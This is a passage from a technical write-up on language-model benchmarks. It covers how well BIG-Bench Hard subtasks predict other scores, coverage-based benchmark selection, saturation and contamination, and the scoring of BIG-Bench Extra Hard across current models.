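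The main search method drew 5,000 random sets of a given size and kept the one that best predicted a held-out family. A set of eight subtasks found this way predicted as well as the 24 entries of BBH, as did random sets of 16. A greedy search, which adds the most helpful subtask at each step, took about five days of computing instead of two. Its results sometimes got worse when it was allowed more subtasks, and at 42 subtasks it did worse than the best of 5,000 random sets.

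None of the eight selected subtasks is in BBH. They include four-digit multiplication, tracking the state of a chess game, physics, and regular past tenses. Three others ask the model to write or rewrite a question or a statement. Ye and colleagues' data include tasks scored by how much the model's text overlaps with a reference text. BBH excludes such tasks, so its results provide no direct evidence about this part of BIG-bench.

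In one case, predictions from BBH put two models in the wrong order. The models were a BIG-G model with 2 billion parameters and a version of GPT-3 called GPT-3 Large:

| Source of the comparison | BIG-G wins | Tie | GPT-3 Large wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted from BBH | 20.1% | 70.1% | 9.8% |
| Predicted from 24 selected subtasks | 19.1% | 56.3% | 24.6% |
| Actual BIG-bench results | 14.3% | 55.3% | 30.4% |

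The BBH predictions also overstated how similar the models were, with 70% ties instead of 55%. Ye and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so we can't use it to estimate how often BBH gives the wrong order.

### Why hard subtasks can be poor predictors

Ye and colleagues did not test why BBH did badly, but scores near chance are a likely reason. Suppose several models' true accuracies on a two-option subtask are close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 250 questions, the sampling error is about 3.2 points. True differences then account for only 18% of the variance in scores, and the subtask's correlation with any other test can't be expected to exceed √0.18, or about 0.43. If the true accuracies averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the limit would be 0.96. The same problem arises when all the models are close to 100%.

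A subtask's difficulty depends on the models being tested. A subtask that was uninformative about GPT-3 could have distinguished very well between models released a year or two later.

BBH's lack of variety probably matters too, since its subtasks do not cover BIG-bench evenly. A model's results on hard puzzles may be a poor predictor of how well it forms plurals or simplifies a sentence.

### Selection by clustering and by usefulness

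A selection method based on clustering provides evidence that variety matters. After training, the network has a list of numbers for each subtask that summarises how that subtask affects scores. Subtasks with similar lists should have similar patterns of results. Ye and colleagues grouped the subtasks using k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to the centre of its group, and selected the subtask closest to each centre. The resulting sets did at least as well as the best of 5,000 random sets, although the method doesn't directly search for accurate predictions.

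They improved the method by also measuring each subtask's value, defined as the average R² of all the random sets that included it. With sets of eight, each subtask would appear in about 128 of the 5,000, so one lucky set would have little influence. They kept the most valuable quarter of the subtasks and, from these, picked the one closest to each cluster centre. This did at least as well as clustering alone.

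These comparisons may slightly favour clustering. The lists of numbers came from networks trained on random records from all six families, so they probably reflected some results from the families later treated as "new".

### BBH's purpose and the limits of the study

BBH was not designed to predict performance on the rest of BIG-bench. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* attributes BBH's success partly to its ability to reveal models' shortcomings. Ye and colleagues recommend choosing subtasks by hand when an evaluation has a specific goal, such as testing the limits of the best models. They were still surprised that BBH predicted performance on the rest of BIG-bench less accurately than random sets of subtasks did.

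Ye and colleagues' results show that testing many different skills is not enough for a set of subtasks to predict the rest of BIG-bench. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* also describes BBH as a good proxy for general reasoning because it tests so many skills, and that may still be true.

The study's evidence is limited because it covers only six model families, and three of them are versions of BIG-G with similar training. When one version of BIG-G is treated as the new family, the network can often learn from the other versions, but a truly new family would have no such related versions. The study also mostly tests interpolation, where every family and subtask appears somewhere in the training data.

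Predictions for the largest models were worse, but adding a random tenth of such a model's results to the training data raised R² from 0.15 to 0.68 for the largest PaLM and from 0.70 to 0.88 for the largest GPT-3. Running only a tenth of the subtasks on a new model would probably help less, because the random tenth could include results on the same subtasks being predicted, with different numbers of worked examples.

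### Evidence from the OpenLLM Leaderboard

BBH is a better predictor on the leaderboard that supplied Kearns's data. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.96 between BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro across 4,576 models. Someone who had run only BBH could therefore have ranked these models on MMLU-Pro quite accurately. The correlation was still 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters.

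BBH is less informative about some of the leaderboard's other tests. Among 188 well-known models, those that ranked higher on BBH tended to rank slightly lower on competition mathematics (correlation −0.21), although the correlation was positive across the whole leaderboard.

Sha and Zhao also looked for the four of the leaderboard's six tests that best reproduce its overall ranking. They found these to be BBH, MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics and the instruction-following test IFEval. Together, the four tests put about 97% of pairs of models in the same order as all six did. Three tests chosen to be as independent as possible matched the order of about 92% of pairs, and only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten.

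The best set contains two near-duplicates, BBH and MMLU-Pro, because the target was the average of all six tests. Both count toward that average, and four tests naturally reproduce it better than three. A forecaster who wants to predict each test separately has less reason to run both.

### Choosing by coverage

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, gives a rule for that second goal. It selects tests according to how well they predict all the others, with a quantity that economists call facility location, after the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. One version of it is

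coverage = sum over all tests j of the largest r²ᵢⱼ among the selected tests i

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests i and j. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. Each test therefore counts according to its best single predictor in the selected set, and a selected test predicts itself perfectly.

Smola compared this approach with others on 11 tables of scores, one of which contains the leaderboard's subtasks. The largest has results from 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. These are the R² values for predicting the remaining subjects:

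| Subjects run | Chosen by coverage | Chosen by average correlation | Chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The coverage column uses plain correlations instead of squared ones, which made almost no difference. Choosing the subjects with the highest average correlation works for the first pick but then does worse than choosing at random, because it keeps adding subjects similar to those already selected. With five or more subjects, careful selection gains only a few hundredths over a random set. When Smola left a group of tests out of the selection targets, the chosen set predicted that group no better than a random set did.

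Maimon and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.90 with another task, or an R² above 0.80 when predicting a task from the others, as a sign that the task is redundant. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose individual questions that are informative about the full score but overlap little with each other. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, select prompts using only their text, which helps when no model has scores on a new test yet, although prompts with similar wording may not produce similar results.

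### Small sets for current models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied the idea to 84 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 133 benchmarks. Published scores covered only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model were enough for the best predictions. One reflects general capability, and the other separates kinds of task, such as coding and competition mathematics.

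Their method predicted a model's other published scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (both sets of expert-level questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). A cheaper set of benchmarks gave an error of 4.55 points. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from five scores each, using only data from before each model's release, and the median error was 4.83 points.

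Smola's results for an earlier version of this table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, are much less encouraging. No selection method did significantly better than choosing at random, and R² was close to zero with five benchmarks. The two studies used different prediction methods, and a median error can be small even if a substantial minority of predictions are far off, whereas large errors lower R² sharply. Smola attributes the failure to missing data, because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

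Correlations found in older models may also fail for new ones. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, identifies this as the main risk of predicting scores on skipped benchmarks. It recommends checking predictions on models that were not used in the selection, and running a benchmark directly if predictions of its scores prove unreliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, because it shows where a model fails and whether it may have seen the questions in training.

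### A worked choice among five subtasks

Suppose a forecaster can run only two of five BBH subtasks and wants to predict the other three. The correlations of 0.93 and 0.11 in this table are from Kearns, and the rest are invented.

| | Penguins | Colored objects | Logical deduction | Sports | Web of lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penguins in a table | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
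| Reasoning about colored objects | 0.93 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Logical deduction | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Sports understanding | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Web of lies | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1 |

Squaring the correlations in the first row gives 100%, 86%, 64%, 36% and 9%, so Penguins in a table explains 59% of the variation on average. Reasoning about colored objects explains 58%. Penguins in a table also has fewer questions, 146 instead of 250, so it is the first choice.

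For the second choice, the forecaster adds each remaining subtask in turn and credits every subtask with its better predictor:

| Added to Penguins in a table | Average share explained |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning about colored objects | 62% |
| Logical deduction | 68% |
| Sports understanding | 72% |
| Web of lies | 77% |

Reasoning about colored objects has the second-highest average correlation with the other subtasks, but it adds only three points because Penguins in a table already predicts most of its variation. Web of lies adds the most. If the forecaster could use a third subtask, Sports understanding would raise the average to 90%.

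The calculation uses only one predictor for each subtask, but a regression could use both. For Logical deduction, the gain would be small: combining Penguins in a table with Web of lies would explain 67% of the variation instead of 64%. These percentages are approximate because Kearns's figures are rank correlations.

Web of lies is a good choice here mainly because the forecaster wants to know its own score. Suppose the forecaster also wants to predict five other language tests, each of which has a correlation of 0.6 with Penguins in a table, 0.7 with Sports understanding and 0.2 with Web of lies. Sports understanding would then be the better second choice, because Penguins in a table and Sports understanding would together explain 60% of the variation on average over all ten tests, compared with 57% for Penguins in a table and Web of lies.

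## Checking whether the suite still separates current models

A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer show which is better. BBH reached this point in under three years. By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% overall and close to 100% on many subtasks. At that level, the gaps between models are not much larger than sampling error, and some of the lost marks come from faulty questions.

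### What a ceiling hides

Suppose a subtask has 250 questions and ten of them have wrong stored answers, so that a model that makes no mistakes scores 96%. Each of these invented models makes half as many mistakes on the sound questions as the one before:

| Model | Mistakes on sound questions | Expected score | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 76.8% | | |
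| B | 10% | 86.4% | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| C | 5% | 91.2% | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| D | 2.5% | 93.6% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| E | 1.25% | 94.8% | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Only the difference between A and B is clearly larger than the noise. If model E scores 94.8%, its true accuracy is probably between 92% and 97.6%. That range is consistent with a model that gets one in 24 sound questions wrong and with one that gets them all right. E's score on this test is therefore of very little use for predicting its score on a harder one.

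An average over the whole suite separates models for longer than scores on single subtasks do. With 6,511 questions, the standard error of the gain from D to E would be about 0.4 points, so a gain of 1.2 points would be detectable. Comparing the two models question by question would reduce the error further, because both answer the same questions.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation from the gap between the best and the fifth-best model on a test:

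saturation index = exp[−(gap / standard error of the gap)²]

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The study found that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. If the best models are tied well below the ceiling, the study calls the test stagnated instead, because it may separate better models again.

The index depends heavily on a debatable choice by Akhtar and colleagues to replace the number of questions with its square root, to keep very large tests from dominating. This would count BBH's 6,511 questions as about 81. The BBH scores of the three DeepSeek base models differ by at most 0.7 points. For the gap between the highest and the lowest, the index is 0.98 with 81 questions, which counts as very high saturation, but 0.24 with all 6,511, which counts as low even though the gap is only 1.2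 standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, but the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed.

A comparison with other tests of the same three models, all from *DeepSeek-V4*, shows the loss of separation without any index:

| Test | V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) | V3.2 (671 billion) | V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) |
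| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH | 86.9% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.4% | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 68.3% | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 28.3% | 55.2% |

V4-Pro's lead on MATH is better evidence that BBH misses a difference in reasoning than its lead in the last two rows. Those two rows may only show that larger models remember more facts.

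### How BBH left the top of the field

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. Developers tended to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models did well on it. On 27 of the benchmarks, at least one of the three developers had passed 80%. Only two of the benchmarks released before 2023 were still below that mark, and both test video understanding. An 80% threshold is a loose definition of saturation, because models that score 80% and 95% are easy to tell apart.

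BBH has followed the same course. The main results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a harder successor to BBH but not BBH itself. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on the Hugging Face website that the OpenLLM Leaderboard was "completed, retired" and recommended checking Chatbot Arena first instead. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as an archived project.

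The closure matters more to forecasters than the lost attention does. Nobody else scores thousands of models on BBH with one set of prompts, so extending Kearns's data to later models requires running those prompts on them. Developers' own scores can't be used instead, because they usually come from chain-of-thought prompts.

### Where it still works in 2026

Very small models are still far from the ceiling. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a model meant to run on small devices, compares five base models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using three worked examples with written reasoning:

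| Base model | BBH |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.5% |
| IronLLM-0.6B | 38.8% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 38.3% |
| IronLLM-0.6B-Light | 35.4% |

The standard error of the difference between two of these scores is about 0.9 points, so BBH separates every pair of neighbours in the ranking except IronLLM-0.6B and MiniCPM5-1B. The ranking has little to do with model size, since the largest model comes fourth. BBH may soon be too hard for models much smaller than these, because blind guessing on the full suite would score about 25%.

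Models that must answer directly also still have room to improve on BBH. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that adds skills to a language model by writing them into its weights. The researchers tested it on Web of lies, Navigate, Boolean expressions and the three versions of Tracking shuffled objects, using the leaderboard's scoring method. Perfect results on these six entries would raise the overall adjusted score by 21.4 points for their Qwen model and 22.5 for their Gemma model. Six of the 24 entries are worth 25 points in total, so the Qwen model was averaging only about 15% on them, and the Gemma model about 10%, after adjustment for chance.

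Other researchers use BBH as a convenient set of questions for experiments that don't aim to rank models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues test whether a reasoning model's confidence in an answer matches how often it is right. That requires some wrong answers, and a model that scores 95% still gets more than 300 questions wrong. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) studies models that pass a text through the same layers several times. The researchers drew only five questions from each of the 27 data files so that they could compare many settings. With 135 questions and one answer per question, the standard error can be as high as 4.3 points. They sampled four answers per question, which reduces the error only partly. Such a test can detect large effects, but it can't replace a BBH score.

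### Whether models have seen the questions

BBH's questions and answers have been public since 2022, so high scores could partly come from memory. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, the parent collection, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Outsiders cannot check most models for such contamination. Deveci and Ataman write that it is generally unknown whether benchmarks saturate more because of better abilities or contaminated training data.

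Researchers sometimes train on BBH openly, because it has no separate training set. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), a study of how to shorten chains of thought, randomly splits the questions in the 17 data files with lettered options into 3,258 for training and 816 for testing. This is legitimate for the study's purpose, but if someone later ran the full BBH on a model trained this way, half of the questions would already have been in its training data.

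A contamination check on IronLLM removed test questions that shared wording or meaning with passages in its training data, then scored the model again. On most benchmarks, the score changed by no more than 2.5 points, and on several it rose. A change that small is reassuring for a model that scores 39% on BBH, but an advantage of 2.5 points would be enough to reverse the order of the three DeepSeek models.

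A search for overlapping text can also miss the most likely form of contamination. A program can generate any number of new Web of lies questions with different names, and a model that trains on them gets better at that template without ever seeing a BBH question. Its score is then a fair measure of skill at such puzzles, but a forecaster who treats it as a sign of general reasoning will overestimate the model's other abilities.

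Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping questions private slows saturation, but their evidence is thin because only four of their 60 benchmarks had private questions. For BBH's algorithmic subtasks, a better check is to generate new questions, some from the old template and some from a changed one. A model will do worse on all the new questions if it has memorised answers, but only on the changed ones if it has just learned the template.

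### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), released in 2025, replaces each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill, using inputs about six times as long. For example, BBH's Hyperbaton task tests knowledge of the normal English order of adjectives, while its BBEH replacement requires the model to work out an unfamiliar order from examples. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), each task has 200 questions, except Disambiguation QA, which has 120. The Inspect Evals page for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* also describes a smaller version with 20 questions per task. Those are enough for a rough overall score, but the standard error on a single task can reach 11 points.

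BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) tuned its difficulty against two reference models, one general-purpose and one trained to reason at length, making each task harder until both scored below 70%. BBEH therefore has the same kind of selection bias as BBH. Its low initial scores show that it contains questions these two models got wrong, but are weaker evidence of how hard the underlying skills are.

The developers also chose an unusual average, the harmonic mean. For N tasks with scores s₁ to s_N, it is

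harmonic mean = N / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_N)

These two invented models have the same ordinary average on four tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 75% | 75% | 8% | 2% | 40% | 6.1% |

The harmonic mean stops a model from making up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. Raising model B's first score to 85% would barely change it. (BBEH adds one percentage point to every score before averaging, so that a zero on one task doesn't reduce the whole result to zero.)

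That makes the harmonic mean awkward to forecast. On a task with 200 questions, 2% is four correct answers. If model B happened to get two more right, its harmonic mean would rise by about a third, from 6.1% to 8.2%. Forecasting the harmonic mean mostly means forecasting scores on the weakest tasks, where chance has the largest effect relative to the score.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the original results, the best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of 9.8% and a plain accuracy over all questions of 23.9%. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a harmonic mean of 44.8% and a plain accuracy of 54.2%. Many later reports give plain accuracy, and much of the confusion about progress on BBEH comes from mixing the two measures. For example, the tracking website LLM Stats lists the 9.8% and 44.8% harmonic means on its *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page next to a leading plain accuracy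 of 74.4%.

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google DeepMind, achieved that score. The fair comparison is with 54.2%, so the best published result rose by about 20 points in roughly a year and a half. The tracker lists only nine models, and the best current models probably score higher. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd on Chatbot Arena in June 2026. BBEH still leaves a model of that strength room to improve, but it may leave the leading models much less.

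At the other end of the scale, BBEH separates models poorly. *ReSyn* tested a model of about 7 billion parameters that did worse than a rule of always giving each task's most common answer. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports these results for larger open models:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmonic mean | Responses with no readable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
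| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% |

The three models look equally accurate, but for different reasons. Llama nearly always gave an answer and was usually wrong. GPT-OSS, which reasons at length, often gave no readable answer, but when it did, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 21% for Llama. The unreadable responses may have been to harder questions, so 46% probably overstates its accuracy. Still, a forecaster who used only the accuracy column would miss a large difference in ability.

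### Uneven gains from reasoning training

Many developers now train models to reason at length before answering, often by rewarding correct solutions. On BBEH, these reasoning models had their largest advantage over general-purpose ones in counting, planning and arithmetic, and their smallest in humour, sarcasm and causation. Similarly, in the older BBH results, written reasoning greatly improved scores on Web of lies and Object counting but did not improve them on Ruin names or Snarks.

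One likely cause is that programs can check a sum or a plan, so developers can produce large amounts of training material for such tasks. *ReSyn* (2026) automates this by having software create new kinds of reasoning problem. Training on them raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BBEH from roughly 11% to 14%, a relative gain of about 27%. Nobody has a program that can check whether a joke is funny. The tests could also cause some of the unevenness, because people disagree about jokes and a disputed answer key limits how much any model can gain.

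The Gemma results show how reasoning training affects forecasts based on model size. The logistic curve in this table is fitted only to the three smallest Gemma 4 models, with the chance floor set to zero for simplicity. The parameter counts come from *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's documentation for the model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Actual BBEH accuracy | Accuracy on the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
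| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2 | 64.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 | 74.4% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B, without written reasoning | 27 | 19.3% | 69% |

Within one generation, size predicts scores well, and the forecast for the 31B model is only three points too low. The same curve is 50 points too high for Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly as large. That error reflects both written reasoning and every other improvement between the two generations, and these scores can't separate their effects. A forecaster in 2025 who extrapolated from Gemma 3 would have predicted far too low a score for Gemma 4.

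Even the good forecast depends on which parameters we count. The two smallest models have 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters, but 5.1 and 8 billion if we include the large tables they use only to look up words. Using those totals raises the forecast for the 31B model from 71% to 83%. The 26B-A4B model uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for each word, and a forecast based on that number would be 30%, less than half its real score.

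Adding a yes-or-no variable for reasoning training would fix part of the problem, but its effect would have to differ by subtask. Suppose that among older models, sarcasm scores rose eight points for every ten-point rise in counting scores. If reasoning training lifts a model's counting score from 40% to 80%, the old relationship predicts that its sarcasm score will rise from 60% to 92%. If the sarcasm score rises only to 63%, the forecast is 29 points too high, even though the model's size hasn't changed and its counting score is correct.
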